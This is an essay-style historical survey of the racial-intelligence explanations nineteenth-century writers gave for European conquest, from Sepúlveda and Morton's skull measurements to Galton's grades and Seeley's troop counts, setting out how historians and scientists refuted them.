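# Racial intelligence theories of European conquest and how historians refuted them

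## The claim that conquest proved superior intelligence

Between the sixteenth century and the early twentieth, European states conquered or settled most of the Americas, Australia and Africa, and much of Asia. They often did so far from home, with small forces, against much larger populations. In the nineteenth century, many European and American writers claimed that Europeans won because they were born more intelligent than the peoples they defeated. Historians and anthropologists have since abandoned that explanation. They now point to epidemic disease, ships and guns, military rivalry within Europe, geography, and the politics of the conquered regions, though they still argue about how much weight each deserves.

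The racial explanation rests on the inference from conquest, the argument that if one people defeated another, it must have been born more intelligent. People who use this argument rarely state all four of its steps.

1. The victors won because they had some advantage over the defeated.
2. The decisive advantage was mental.
3. It was a general capacity of mind, as opposed to acquired knowledge, tools or institutions.
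4. The victors inherited that capacity by race.

Any one of these steps can fail even if the others hold. The first is doubtful if the invaders won by luck or took credit for a war that other people mostly fought. If the defenders are dying of a disease that the invaders survived in childhood, the invaders' advantage is in their immune systems. Inventing the musket took thought, but the soldier who fires one did not invent it, and his enemy can learn to fire one too, which weakens the third step. Even a real difference in reasoning between two populations might come from schooling, food or childhood illness rather than racial inheritance.

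Evidence against the inference seldom bears on all four steps at once. A study of smallpox bears mainly on the second, a study of gun-founding on the third, and a study of how immigrants' children differ from their parents on the fourth. On the third step, a racial theorist can grant that steel and gunpowder won the battles and still ask why only one side had them. This moves the inference from the battle to the invention, where the same four steps must hold again. An explanation of conquest that stops at the guns does not answer him, so historians separate proximate causes, the immediate means of victory such as steel or smallpox, from ultimate causes, the older conditions that explain why one side had them.

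Victory is evidence of greater intelligence only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the victors had not been more intelligent. If smallpox or cannon would have brought victory anyway, the conquest is little or no evidence of superior intelligence. This does not prove the conclusion false, and the theorists also offered other evidence for it, including skull measurements and later test scores, which must be answered separately.

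### Race as the theorists used the word

In sixteenth-century English, a race was a lineage, a nation or an ethnic group. The nineteenth-century theorists used the word for a large division of humanity whose members shared a common descent and passed on fixed bodily features, a characteristic temperament and a level of intelligence. Naturalists had already linked bodily and mental traits. In 1767 the Swedish botanist Carl Linnaeus sorted human beings into varieties by skin, hair and build, and also gave each variety a character, describing Europeans as inventive and Africans as lazy and capricious. Scholars disagree over whether he intended a ranking. Modern genetics does not support the existence of races as the nineteenth-century theorists defined them.

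Scientific racism is the use of scientific methods or language to rank human races by inborn worth or ability. Later critics gave it that name. One branch was polygenism, the theory that human races had separate origins or were separate species. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish judge Lord Kames argued that neither climate nor the state of society could explain the differences between peoples, and concluded that they came from distinct stocks. Charles White, an English physician, held in 1799 that God had created each race for its own region.

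Their opponents, the monogenists, believed that all humans shared a single origin, but they were not egalitarians. The Comte de Buffon in France and Johann Blumenbach in Germany thought that the first humans were white and that climate, disease and diet had caused the other races to degenerate. They also thought that better food and a milder climate could reverse the change within a few generations, which weakens any claim of permanent, inborn superiority.

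### Natural slaves, from Aristotle to Valladolid

Long before anyone ranked races scientifically, philosophers had tied the right to rule to mental ability. In *Politics*, Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. He held that those who can foresee with the mind are natural masters of those who can only carry out such plans with their bodies. In his view, a natural slave can follow reason in others but does not possess it himself. Aristotle compared the master's rule to the soul's rule over the body and to human rule over tame animals, and he thought it benefited both master and slave.

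Greek custom gave captives to the victor, and some people defended the custom by arguing that virtue, when it has the means, is best able to compel, so "power seems to imply virtue". This is close to the first half of the inference from conquest, but it concerns virtue, which is broader than intelligence. Aristotle reported the view but did not accept capture as proof that someone was a natural slave, because the war might have been unjust and a man of the highest rank does not become slavish by being captured and sold. He also hesitated over heredity. People suppose that good men descend from good men, and he thought that nature may intend this but cannot always achieve it.

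Readers who wanted to justify empire ignored these reservations. Early in the sixteenth century, the Scottish theologian John Mair declared that the people of the Caribbean lived like beasts and were natural slaves, so whoever first occupied their lands could justly govern them. The fullest version of the argument came from Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a Spanish priest and court scholar whose Latin translation of Aristotle's *Politics* appeared in 1548. His dialogue *On the Just Causes for War against the Indians*, written around 1545, answers critics of the Spanish wars in the Americas. His spokesman, Democrates, explains that lawyers use the word slavery for a condition imposed by superior force or human law, while philosophers use it for "inferior intelligence along with inhuman and barbarous customs", in the translation printed in Columbia College's *The New World*. Democrates argues that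 people who excel in prudence and talent are natural masters even if they are physically weaker, and that they may make war on natural slaves who refuse to obey them.

Most of Sepúlveda's evidence concerned customs. He wrote that the Indians had no alphabet or written laws, and that they sacrificed and ate human beings. He argued that their fine craftsmanship proved nothing, since birds and spiders also build things that no human can copy. Mexico was harder for him to dismiss because it had planned cities, commerce and elected kings. He argued that its people must have been born to slavery because they could have set up a freer state whenever a king died, but never did.

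One item in Sepúlveda's list does come from the battlefield. He claimed that thousands upon thousands of Indians had fled from fewer than a hundred Spaniards. He was using conquest as evidence about the nature of the conquered some three centuries before racial theorists regularly did so. But he offered the flight as a sign of cowardice, and he was arguing about what the Spaniards could lawfully do, not explaining why they had won.

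It is also doubtful that Sepúlveda took the fourth step and thought the inferiority permanent. Fernández-Santamaria (1975), in *Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda on the Nature of the American Indians*, argues that Sepúlveda rested the Spanish claim on superior culture, and quotes a letter in which he denied wanting to enslave the Indians. Scholars also dispute whether his Latin *servus* means slave or serf. In another translation of the dialogue, *The Second Democrates*, Sepúlveda writes that Spanish rule would turn barbarians into civilized men, so far as they are capable of it. The proviso leaves room for an inborn limit, but a programme of education would make little sense if he thought their inferiority was fixed at birth.

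His chief opponent was Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and former bishop of Chiapa in southern Mexico, who returned to Spain in 1547 to campaign against the wars. On 16 April 1550 the emperor Charles V ordered all conquests in the New World to stop until a panel of theologians and royal councillors had decided how to conduct them justly. According to the historian Lewis Hanke in *Aristóteles e os índios americanos*, the fourteen judges at Valladolid had to decide whether the king could lawfully make war on the Indians before preaching to them, so as to subject them first and instruct them more easily afterwards. Popular accounts often say that the panel debated whether Indians had souls, but Pope Paul III had already declared them truly men in 1537.

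Sepúlveda and Las Casas argued their cases separately, in sessions held from August to September 1550 and again in April and May 1551. Sepúlveda spoke first, for three hours, and was absent when Las Casas read out his own much longer case. The rest of the exchange was largely written. Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes (2023) translated it in *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation*: a summary by the theologian Domingo de Soto, Sepúlveda's answers to twelve objections, and twelve replies from Las Casas. Much of it is about scripture. When Sepúlveda protested that he wanted the Indians subdued and not destroyed, Las Casas asked whether anyone could wage war without killing, and exactly how many deaths Sepúlveda had in mind.

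Las Casas used Aristotle to answer Sepúlveda's Aristotelian argument about natural slavery. His *In Defense of the Indians* points out that the *Politics* describes barbarians with lawful governments. Las Casas argued that peoples without writing had governed kingdoms and cities sensibly, and that such states could not last long if their people lacked reason. A people could therefore be barbarian, in the sense of foreign and unlettered, without being natural slaves. This challenged Sepúlveda's premise about Indian minds, and it drew on the same Mexican institutions that Sepúlveda had explained away.

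The judges never endorsed Sepúlveda, and the crown refused to let him publish the treatise, but the conquests continued. The treatise was first printed in 1892.

### From the right to rule to the cause of victory

Sepúlveda started from the premise that the Spaniards were wiser and concluded that they were entitled to rule, by force if necessary. People who inferred superiority from conquest reasoned in the opposite direction, taking European rule as proof that Europeans were wiser. The two arguments are easy to confuse, and a writer who holds both is arguing in a circle, because the superiority that justifies the conquest is itself inferred from the conquest.

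Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, argues that for most of the two thousand years after Aristotle, Europeans prized piety above mental aptitude and justified sovereignty by divine or inherited right. He dates the shift towards intelligence to the seventeenth century, when republicans began to want rulers chosen for talent instead of birth, and when Europeans needed to justify colonial expansion. Mair and Sepúlveda, however, had used Aristotle to defend colonial rule before then. Europeans conquered with ships and weapons, and also took this technology as proof that their intellect entitled them to conquer.

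Once Europeans treated tools as proof of intelligence, they could use the supposed inferiority of other peoples' minds to both explain and justify conquest. Cave quotes the historian Michael Adas on Frederic Farrar, a Victorian clergyman who reasoned this way about the destruction of "primitive peoples", including the Tasmanians. Farrar wrote that such peoples had added nothing to the world's knowledge, arts or manufactures. A Spanish theologian would have asked separately whether the war was just, but Farrar treated these peoples' supposed backwardness as the justification.

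Cave finds it hard to name an eighteenth- or nineteenth-century European or North American thinker who wrote about race and did not assert European intellectual superiority. These thinkers disagreed about whether the supposed superiority was cultural or biological, a dispute that concerns the third and fourth steps. Conquered peoples could close a cultural gap with schools and workshops, so it could justify empire only for a time. In Cave's view, the biological doctrine was more attractive politically because it made the gap permanent. By the 1860s, naturalists including Alfred Russel Wallace and Francis Galton supported it.

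### The conquests in dispute

The same few episodes recur in the argument, largely because the European forces were so small. Cortés reported in *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V* that some of his men wanted to leave Mexico when they saw how numerous and powerful its people were and how few the Spaniards were. The Spaniards numbered perhaps four hundred when they first saw the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in November 1519, according to the magazine *American Heritage*.

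The counts below are approximate and leave out the Indigenous allies who fought beside the Spaniards. The list also includes only European successes. Europeans sometimes lost, as in 1896, when an Ethiopian army defeated an Italian-led force of about 17,000 at Adwa.

| Conquest | Dates | Size of the European force |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1519–21 | About 500 soldiers at the landing; about 900 Spaniards at the siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521 |
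| Peru | From 1532; the last Inca stronghold fell in 1572 | 168 men with Francisco Pizarro at Cajamarca in November 1532 |
| Portuguese ports in the Indian Ocean | Goa 1510, Malacca 1511, Hormuz 1515 | About 1,200 men at Malacca, including some Indian auxiliaries |
| British India | From the battle of Plassey, 1757 | About 3,000 men under Robert Clive at Plassey, some two-thirds of them Indian soldiers |
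| Australia | From 1788 | A little over 200 marines, with more than 700 convicts |
| Tasmania | From 1803; heaviest fighting from the mid-1820s to 1831 | 49 people in the first settlement; about 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts in the largest operation, in 1830 |
| Africa | Mainly 1880–1914 | Varied widely; at Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, about 8,000 British troops with some 17,000 Egyptian and Sudanese |

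## Skulls, natural selection and ranked ability, 1839–1871

Sepúlveda had judged the minds of the Mexicans by their customs. Nineteenth-century naturalists wanted something they could measure, and many settled on craniometry, the measurement of skulls, as a stand-in for intelligence. They reasoned that the brain is the organ of the mind, that a larger brain makes a better mind, and that children inherit the size of their parents' skulls. If all that were true, skull measurements could support the last three steps of the inference from conquest without relying on who had beaten whom.

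### Morton's skulls

Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia physician, travelled little and relied on correspondents to send him heads. In time he owned about 900. Morton, in *Crania Americana* (1839), ranked five races by what he called internal capacity, the volume of the braincase. He or his assistant, John Phillips, poured white pepper seed into a skull until it was full, tipped the seed out and measured its volume. Morton left out children and people he classed as idiots, which gave him 256 skulls. His results, in cubic inches, were these:

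| Race, in Morton's terms | Skulls | Average | Largest | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 52 | 87 | 109 | 75 |
| Mongolian | 10 | 83 | 93 | 69 |
| American | 147 | 82 | 100 | 60 |
| Malay | 18 | 81 | 89 | 64 |
| Ethiopian (African) | 29 | 78 | 94 | 65 |

The American average was a misprint. Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, notes that Morton corrected it by hand to 80. The corrected figure agrees with the 79.6 in the book's detailed table and moves Native Americans from third place to fourth.

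Morton thought that the races differed in mind much as they differed in skull. He wrote that Caucasians easily reached the highest intellectual endowments, and that most Native Americans could not follow a long chain of abstract reasoning. He hedged on heredity, conceding that nobody could yet tell how close a Native American family might come to the Caucasian level after several generations of education.

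The skulls from Peru and Mexico were a problem for Morton. He divided Native Americans into "barbarous" tribes and a "Toltecan" family, which included the civilised nations of Mexico, Peru and Bogotá. The barbarous skulls averaged 82.4 cubic inches and the Toltecan ones 76.8, so the people who had built the cities and roads had the smaller braincases. The Toltecan average was also below the African one, which was the lowest in his table of races. Three adult skulls from what he believed was an older Peruvian people, the builders of the great stone monuments near Lake Titicaca, averaged only 73. Morton admitted that anyone would expect such heads to belong to the lowest grade of human intelligence, and that this "was not the case". He wrote that the Incas had a singularly small brain for an intelligent and civilised people.

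Morton sought an explanation in the front of the skull. He accepted phrenology's basic principle that different parts of the brain serve different mental faculties, and he reported that the front chamber made up a slightly larger share of the Toltecan skull, 42.3 per cent against 41.8 in the tribes he called barbarous. That half-point difference is very small beside the gap of five and a half cubic inches in capacity. Head-binding, which was common in Peru, does not explain the small capacities either. Morton came to give it a larger part in shaping the long Peruvian skulls, according to a later critic's essay, *On the Supposed Prevalence of One Cranial Type*. But binding mostly displaces the brain rather than shrinking it. Eight skulls that Columbia River tribes had deliberately flattened averaged about 79 cubic inches, almost exactly the figure for Native Americans as a whole.

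Individual skulls varied more than Morton's racial averages did. Three skulls from an ancient burial place at Otumba in Mexico held 74, 76 and 87 cubic inches, a range of 13 cubic inches, while his highest and lowest racial averages were nine apart.

Morton explained the conquest of Peru without mentioning skull size. He was astonished that "a handful of brigands" had ruined a powerful empire, and he listed their weapons, armour and horses, their capture of the king, and the reinforcements that the gold attracted. He also blamed the Peruvians' lack of courage, and thought they could have held out for more than fifty years with a quarter of the Araucanians' valour. The Araucanians, now known as the Mapuche, lived in southern Chile, and Spain had fought them for three centuries without subduing them. They had cavalry squadrons within seventeen years of first meeting Europeans. Morton had three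 of their skulls, which averaged 79 cubic inches, slightly below his figure for all Native Americans. Three skulls are too few to prove much, but in his own data a people's skull size matched neither its civilisation nor its success in war.

Slaveholders paid more attention to the ranking than to the exceptions. After Morton died in 1851, a medical journal in Charleston called him the South's benefactor for helping to give black people their "true position as an inferior race", according to Scientific American's *Defending Stephen Jay Gould's Crusade against Biological Determinism*.

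### Did Morton bend his figures?

In 1978 the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Science* that Morton had unconsciously bent his data towards the ranking he expected, a charge he repeated in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). Gould's most original evidence came from a change in Morton's method. Morton had found that filling skulls with seed gave inconsistent results, and in 1841 he began to use lead shot. His *Observations on the Size of the Brain in Various Races* (1849) contains figures for 623 skulls filled with shot an eighth of an inch across.

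Morton measured skulls by filling them with seed, which can be packed down with a thumb, and later with shot, which cannot. If he had packed seed tightly into white skulls and filled black skulls loosely, the change to shot should have raised the African average more than the Caucasian one. Gould tried to reconstruct which skulls Morton had measured by both methods, and found a rise of 5.4 cubic inches for Africans and 1.8 for Caucasians. Gould did not accuse Morton of fraud, because Morton had published his figures openly.

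Gould also objected to how Morton calculated his averages. Peruvian skulls made up about a quarter of the Native American sample and lowered its average, while Morton included only three Hindu skulls in the Caucasian sample because Hindu skulls were small. Morton also didn't adjust for sex or body size, although larger people tend to have larger heads.

In 1988 John Michael re-measured many of the skulls and found Morton broadly accurate. Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues repeated the work with a more refined method in *The Mismeasure of Science* (2011). They confirmed Morton's shot measurements, found mistakes in Gould's analysis, and suggested that Gould was the better example of a biased scientist. Malik, who had used Gould's account in his own work, told his readers in *Seeing what you want to see* (2011) that it was apparently Gould who had distorted the results.

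Gould, however, had never disputed the shot measurements. He had assumed they were right and used them to check the seed measurements. Measuring the skulls a third time therefore could not answer his main charge, as several critics pointed out, including Michael Weisberg and Paul in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*.

Mitchell found better evidence in Morton's copy of his 1840 catalogue, where Morton had written seed measurements for at least 51 skulls. This let Mitchell compare seed and shot measurements of the same skull. Switching from seed to shot added an average of 3.4 cubic inches to 22 Caucasian skulls and 1.9 to five African ones, the opposite of what we would expect if Gould were right. Gould had probably compared different sets of skulls. Morton borrowed many skulls for the 1839 book and never measured them again, so by Gould's count only 18 of the 29 African skulls and 19 of the 49 Caucasian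 ones were in both sets. Five African skulls are a small sample, and much of the seed data is still missing. Gould may still be right about the seed, but no known measurement supports him.

Even if Morton's measurements were perfect, they would not support his ranking of minds. In 1836 the German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann filled 248 skulls with millet seed and weighed the seed. He compared the ranges for each race, which overlapped so widely that he saw no anatomical reason to place Africans below Europeans in intellect, and he used his results to argue against slavery. Tiedemann never calculated racial averages, but Mitchell later did, and they put Caucasians first and Africans last, as Morton's had. Morton's ranges also overlapped. His largest African skull held 94 cubic inches and his smallest Caucasian skull held 75. Neither man explained why he had chosen his statistic, and neither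 had a measure of intelligence to compare with the skulls.

### Prescott, Knox and Gobineau on conquest

Writers on the conquests differed widely in how much they attributed to race. The Boston historian William Hickling Prescott, in his *History of the Conquest of Mexico* (1843), considered Spanish civilisation higher than Aztec civilisation and admired Cortés as a leader. But he also wrote that "the Indian empire was in a manner conquered by Indians", because the Aztecs' own subjects and enemies had brought them down under European direction. He thought a united empire might have defied the invaders. Prescott believed the Spaniards had an advantage in knowledge, but his explanation of the conquest did not depend on an inborn one.

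Robert Knox, a Scottish anatomist who had been an army surgeon in South Africa, thought race explained nearly everything. In *The Races of Men* (1850) he described the conquests of Mexico and Peru as contests of the strong against the feeble, and of the fair races against the dark. He wrote that the dark races had been slaves to the fair since the earliest times, which inclined him to think that "there must be a physical and, consequently, a psychological inferiority". He based this inference almost entirely on conquest. Skull size was weak evidence for it, because Tiedemann had found some very large African skulls in Knox's own museum. Knox suggested that the supposed inferiority might lie in the quality of the brain, but admitted that he had seen few examples.

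Knox did not apply the inference to European defeats. He conceded that formerly enslaved people had driven the French out of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, but he asked whether the climate was responsible and declared that a thousand white men could beat all the black people of the island in one battle. Fever did kill a great many French soldiers there, but Knox made no similar allowance for disease among the Mexicans, who had fought Cortés during a smallpox epidemic. He also did not think the victors were especially clever. He wrote that the Saxon "invents nothing", though he described him as strong, hard-working and sure of himself.

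Some readers have also seen Knox as a critic of colonialism. In *Robert Knox*, the online anthology Theories of Race stresses that he condemned the Boers' contempt for Africans and wanted each race left alone in its own region. He wrote that the British had seized North America by no right except might. Yet he also argued that England's safety required it to force the Celts out of Ireland, and added that he was not speaking of justice. He denied that racial superiority gave anyone a right to conquer, but he was certain that it explained which races conquered others.

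The French diplomat Arthur de Gobineau argued in his *Essay on the Inequality of the Human Races* (1853–55) that civilisation came from the white race, and above all from a branch he called Aryan. He believed that conquest led such a people to decline, because it married into the peoples it conquered and diluted the blood that had made it victorious. Gobineau could explain any victory by enough Aryan blood and any defeat by too little, since he could judge how much a people had only from its history. The Haitian scholar Anténor Firmin published a book-length reply in 1885.

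### Wallace and Darwin on extinction

Gobineau and Knox had no mechanism that could make one race more intelligent than another. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, offered one to the Anthropological Society of London in *The Origin of Human Races and the Antiquity of Man* (1864). He began with animals. An animal that falls sick or runs slowly soon dies, because no other adult will feed or protect it. Natural selection therefore keeps reshaping animals' bodies as their surroundings change.

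Wallace argued that human beings escape this pressure. They feed the sick and divide up work, so a weak or short-sighted man can survive. When the climate turns cold they make warmer clothes, and when the game grows larger they make sharper spears. Once people could do such things, Wallace argued, selection stopped changing their bodies and began to act on their minds. He held that tribes with more foresight, self-restraint, sympathy and ability to act together then increased, while the others dwindled.

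Wallace then argued that surviving harsh winters takes more planning than living in the tropics, so selection should produce more capable minds in cold countries. As evidence, he claimed that the great invasions had all run from north to south and that no civilisation had ever arisen by itself in the tropics. Mexico and Peru looked like exceptions, but he answered that their civilisations stood on high, barren plateaux and that Mexico's had come from the north.

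Wallace concluded from this that Europeans were superior in intellect, morals and body, and that the peoples they met in the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and New Zealand were bound to die out. He wrote that these peoples died out "not from any one special cause" but through an unequal mental and physical struggle. He compared this to the spread of European weeds, which he said were overrunning North America and Australia and extinguishing native plants by their greater vigour. He predicted that the process would end when a single race filled the world, with no member inferior to the noblest people then living. This is an early case of social Darwinism, the application of natural selection to competition between nations, races or classes.

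Wallace took the invasions from the north as evidence of superior minds, then used superior minds to explain the European invasions. He gave no separate measure of anyone's intelligence. His comparison with weeds weakens his argument, because if European plants could displace native ones without being more intelligent, European people might have done the same. The historian Alfred Crosby later gave an ecological explanation for the spread of both.

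Wallace's timing is also a problem. He insisted that selection works very slowly and changes the brain no faster than other organs. Yet he said that Europeans had risen from savagery in a few centuries, and he quoted a historian who thought the New Zealand of his own day was much like Britain when the Romans arrived. Selection could hardly have remade the British mind since then. Wallace could reply that the Britons had the capacity all along, but a Roman who reasoned as he did would have denied that, and Wallace had no better grounds for denying the same capacity to the Māori. The Māori did not die out, and there are now far more of them than in 1864.

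Few in the audience liked the lecture. According to Theories of Race's *Alfred Russel Wallace*, most members of the society were polygenists and resisted any account based on Darwin. Wallace soon changed his view of the brain. By 1870 he thought that so-called savages had brains only slightly inferior to a philosopher's and far larger than their way of life required, so he concluded that natural selection could not have produced such brains.

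Darwin accepted much of the 1864 argument. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he wrote that civilised nations were supplanting barbarous ones everywhere except where a deadly climate stopped them, and that they succeeded "mainly, though not exclusively, through their arts, which are the products of the intellect". He considered competition between tribes and races the chief cause of extinction.

However, when Darwin described how peoples actually disappeared, he wrote mostly about other causes, such as settlers taking land for farming and hunters being unable or unwilling to change their habits. He also wrote that new diseases killed large numbers until the most susceptible people had died. He found it mysterious that the first meeting of long-separated peoples seemed to cause disease by itself. In the second edition, of 1874, he added many pages of population figures and concluded that the strongest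 cause was often lowered fertility and ill health, especially among children. He reported that only two of the last nine Tasmanian women at one settlement had ever had children, and that those two had borne three between them. He compared such cases to wild animals that stop breeding in captivity.

None of these causes depended on the intelligence of the people who died. Darwin named several causes that an investigator could check, whereas Wallace had refused to name any special cause. Darwin still accepted the racial hierarchy, but his own evidence on extinction gave it little support.

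### Galton's grades

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Darwin's cousin Francis Galton tried to measure the gap between races. He assumed that natural ability varies as height does, with most people near the average and fewer towards the extremes. He divided the scale above the average into equal steps, classes A to G, and put everyone beyond G in class X. Small letters, starting with a, marked the matching steps below the average. Each higher class was therefore rarer than the last, with one person in 16 in class C, one in 64 in class D and one in 4,300 in class F.

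Each step on this scale is a grade, equal to about 0.7 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) by Galton's frequencies. Two grades would therefore be roughly 21 points on a modern IQ scale. To compare two races, Galton looked for classes that seemed equal in ability. If the E of one race matched the C of another, he ranked the first race two grades lower. The method works only if ability varies equally within every race. Galton conceded that this could not be strictly true, but thought it close enough for a rough estimate.

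A small shift in a group's average ability has a large effect on the number of people at the top. Galton calculated that raising the English average by one grade would multiply the men in class G seventeenfold. He could also reverse the calculation to infer a race's average from the number of eminent people it had produced. But eminence depends on opportunity as well as ability, as Galton saw. He wrote that achievements would settle the comparison between black and white Americans if black Americans had suffered "no social disabilities". Since they had, he turned to four kinds of what he called rougher data.

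Starting with the most eminent men, Galton put Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Saint-Domingue, in class F and said that Africans and their descendants had very rarely produced his equal. He therefore matched the top of his scale for black people, above class G, with class F on his scale for white people, and concluded that the races were at least two grades apart. Toussaint had spent decades in slavery before he commanded armies against European powers. Galton treated him as the ceiling for his race and did not ask how many others had never had such a chance.

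His next evidence came from the middle of the scale. Black people quite often became thriving merchants, he wrote, and so reached the level of the white C or even D. He matched those classes with the black E and F, which again put the difference at two grades. He was judging ability by success in business, only four years after American slavery ended.

Galton compared the natural ability of the races using meetings between white travellers and African chiefs, which resembled the conquests on a small scale. He reasoned that a chief has excellent training in ruling men and keeps his place by force of character, yet a traveller, who has to face such chiefs wherever he goes, "almost invariably holds his own". Galton had discussed this with people he thought competent, and could recall only a few cases in which the white man was the inferior. He put the difference at three grades, and attributed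 one to the chief's poorer education and two to natural ability.

The meeting gives no basis for either figure. The traveller often had guns, trade goods and the prospect of European help, so the chief had reasons to be polite to him. The traveller also wrote the report and decided which of them was the better man. Galton had been such a traveller himself, in what is now Namibia. He treated an unequal encounter as a measurement of ability, and chose the deduction for education without any data on how education affected ability.

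For the bottom of the scale, Galton relied on books about black servants in America and on his own impressions of Africa, where he thought people's mistakes childish. He decided that the African grade c was as low as the English grade e, again a difference of two grades. The four estimates agree closely, but they are not independent, because Galton made all of them from anecdotes about people whom Europeans had enslaved, employed or visited while armed. He also placed Australians at least one grade below Africans, but declined to present his evidence.

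Galton then ranked the ancient Athenians above the English. He counted fourteen illustrious men, among them Pericles, Socrates, Plato and Phidias, whom Athens and its territory had produced between 530 and 430 BC. Assuming 90,000 free-born inhabitants and three generations to a century, he calculated that 135,000 males had lived there in that period, about half of whom would have survived past 26. Fourteen out of 67,500 is one in 4,822, close to the frequency of class F. But Galton judged these men equal to or better than the rarest minds in modern England, and so well above the English class F. He concluded that the average Athenian stood nearly two grades above the average Englishman, about as far as he had placed the English above Africans.

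Galton's count leaves out 40,000 resident foreigners and 400,000 slaves. With them included, the same fourteen men are one in about 28,000, which reduces the Athenian lead by more than half a grade. Galton left the slaves out because he was estimating the ability of the free-born stock. The choice was also sensible because a slave had little chance to become a general or a playwright, but he made no numerical allowance for slavery when he ranked black Americans.

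Athens is also a problem for the view that the ablest race prevails. Sparta defeated the city in 404 BC, Macedon defeated it in 338 BC, and Rome later ruled it. If victory measures ability, the Macedonians and Romans were abler than the Athenians. Galton ranked Athens by its books and statues and did not mention these defeats. He thought that the Athenians had declined because they avoided marriage, grew lax in their morals and mixed with immigrants, and he regretted that they had not spread and displaced inferior populations. By his account, a people two grades more intelligent than the English can still disappear for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Theories of Race's *Francis Galton* points out that elsewhere in the book he credited success to sociability instead, writing that "the most social race is sure to prevail".

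In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin answered writers who had objected that if natural selection favoured intellect, the Greeks should have kept rising and filled the whole of Europe. He replied that selection does not guarantee such progress, and that a people with great advantages may still perish because it lacks some other quality. He suggested that the Greeks might have failed because their many small states did not hold together, because their country was small, or because they kept slaves or were too sensual. He added that the western Europeans of his day owed little or none of their superiority to descent from the Greeks.

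## Imperial writers dispute the reason for European rule, 1883–1920

Galton rated the Athenians two grades abler than the English, yet the Athenians declined. From the 1880s several widely read writers on empire went further and looked for a cause of European rule other than superior intellect. Most of them did not oppose empire, and they disagreed much more about why Europeans ruled than about whether they should.

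### India's share in the conquest of India

John Robert Seeley, Regius professor of modern history at Cambridge, became famous for writing about the empire, though he never visited it. Parry (2024), in *John Robert Seeley, Liberalism and empire*, dates his lectures on India to early 1882 and reports that the resulting 1883 book sold 80,000 copies in two years. Seeley wanted to correct popular historians such as Macaulay and Charles Kingsley, and the Conservatives around Disraeli, who credited the empire to the genius of the Anglo-Saxon race.

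Seeley's lecture "How We Conquered India", printed in *The Expansion of England*, starts from the puzzle of how England could conquer so large a country. England had about twelve million people when the conquest began, and no large army. It was often at war with France, and in the same years it failed to subdue three million colonists in America. Yet the East India Company, a trading corporation with a royal charter, took most of a country of two hundred million people, and the English paid no extra tax for it and hardly noticed the loss of men. Seeley argued that even if one English soldier were worth ten or twenty Indians, England would not have had enough soldiers.

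The answer lay in who served in the Company's armies. Seeley gave these figures, the last of them for the army of his own day:

| Date | Europeans | Indians | Europeans in the whole force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | 9,000 | 45,000 | 1 in 6 |
| 1808 | 25,000 | 130,000 | About 1 in 6 |
| 1857, at the mutiny | 45,000 | 235,000 | About 1 in 6 |
| Early 1880s | 65,000 | 135,000 | About 1 in 3 |

He put the European share of the army before the mutiny at about a fifth because he mistakenly compared the number of Europeans with the number of Indians instead of the whole army. The true share was smaller, which makes his case stronger.

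British histories emphasised battles won against odds of ten to one. In nearly all of them, sepoys, the Company's Indian soldiers, outnumbered the Europeans on the winning side. Seeley found no complaint that the sepoys fought badly, so any claim from these odds that one Englishman equalled ten Indians would apply equally to a sepoy. He concluded that the difference lay mainly in discipline, military science and sometimes leadership. He cited James Mill, who had attributed the conquest to two discoveries, both made first by the French: Indian armies were weak against European discipline, and Indians in European service easily learned it. Because this discipline could be taught, the advantage it gave is not evidence of inborn intelligence.

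Seeley pointed to other state-builders in eighteenth-century India to answer a claim that could be made for Anglo-Saxon genius, that organising and commanding the sepoys proved English superiority. As the Mughal empire broke up after 1707, soldiers for hire were everywhere, and anyone who could pay them could compete for power. Hyder Ali rose from the ranks to rule Mysore. The Company started with more than he did: money, two or three fortresses, command of the sea, the credit of a major European state, and a corporate existence that fever could not end. Seeley asked his students to imagine that Parsi merchants in Bombay had hired troops and able generals to protect their trade. They might have won the same battles, and everyone would have called the result a revolution inside India.

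The Mughal conquests were harder to reconcile with a belief in English genius. Babur, who founded the dynasty, began with a small kingdom in Afghanistan, and within about seventy years the empire covered half of India. Seeley argued that if the British conquest proved racial gifts, Babur's followers must have had greater ones, since they did as much with less. He added that great conquerors had usually been less civilised than the peoples they conquered, at least until recent inventions gave the civilised better weapons.

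Seeley thought so many Indians fought for a foreign company because India was a geographical expression, like Europe, and its people had no common nationality to betray. Most already lived under foreign rulers. Napoleon had used Bavarians against Austrians in the same way, though he never hired a German army to conquer Germany. India, Seeley wrote, "has rather conquered herself". The British had put down the mutiny of 1857 largely with troops from the Punjab and Nepal, and Seeley warned that if Indians ever came to think it shameful to help the foreigner, British rule would end almost at once.

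Seeley's view of Indian politics is weaker than his troop counts. He was not a specialist on India, and he dismissed the Marathas, who had built the largest Hindu power of the age, as an organisation of plunder. But the troop counts do not depend on that view, and they support for India what Prescott had said of Mexico forty years earlier, that local people did much of the fighting for the conquerors.

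### What Seeley still believed

Seeley still did not oppose British rule. He was sure that the British brought a higher and more vigorous civilisation to India, but he credited it to Europe as a whole and not to the English. He compared Indian civilisation to that of medieval Europe and blamed its condition on centuries of foreign conquest. "We are not cleverer than the Hindu," he told his students. He argued that European ideas were better tested and so gave more practical power. He was thus explaining European power by accumulated knowledge, which Indians could acquire.

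He also thought that withdrawal would be a crime, even if it might have been better never to create the empire. The British had weakened India's old governing classes and undermined its beliefs, so in his view the country could no longer do without British rule.

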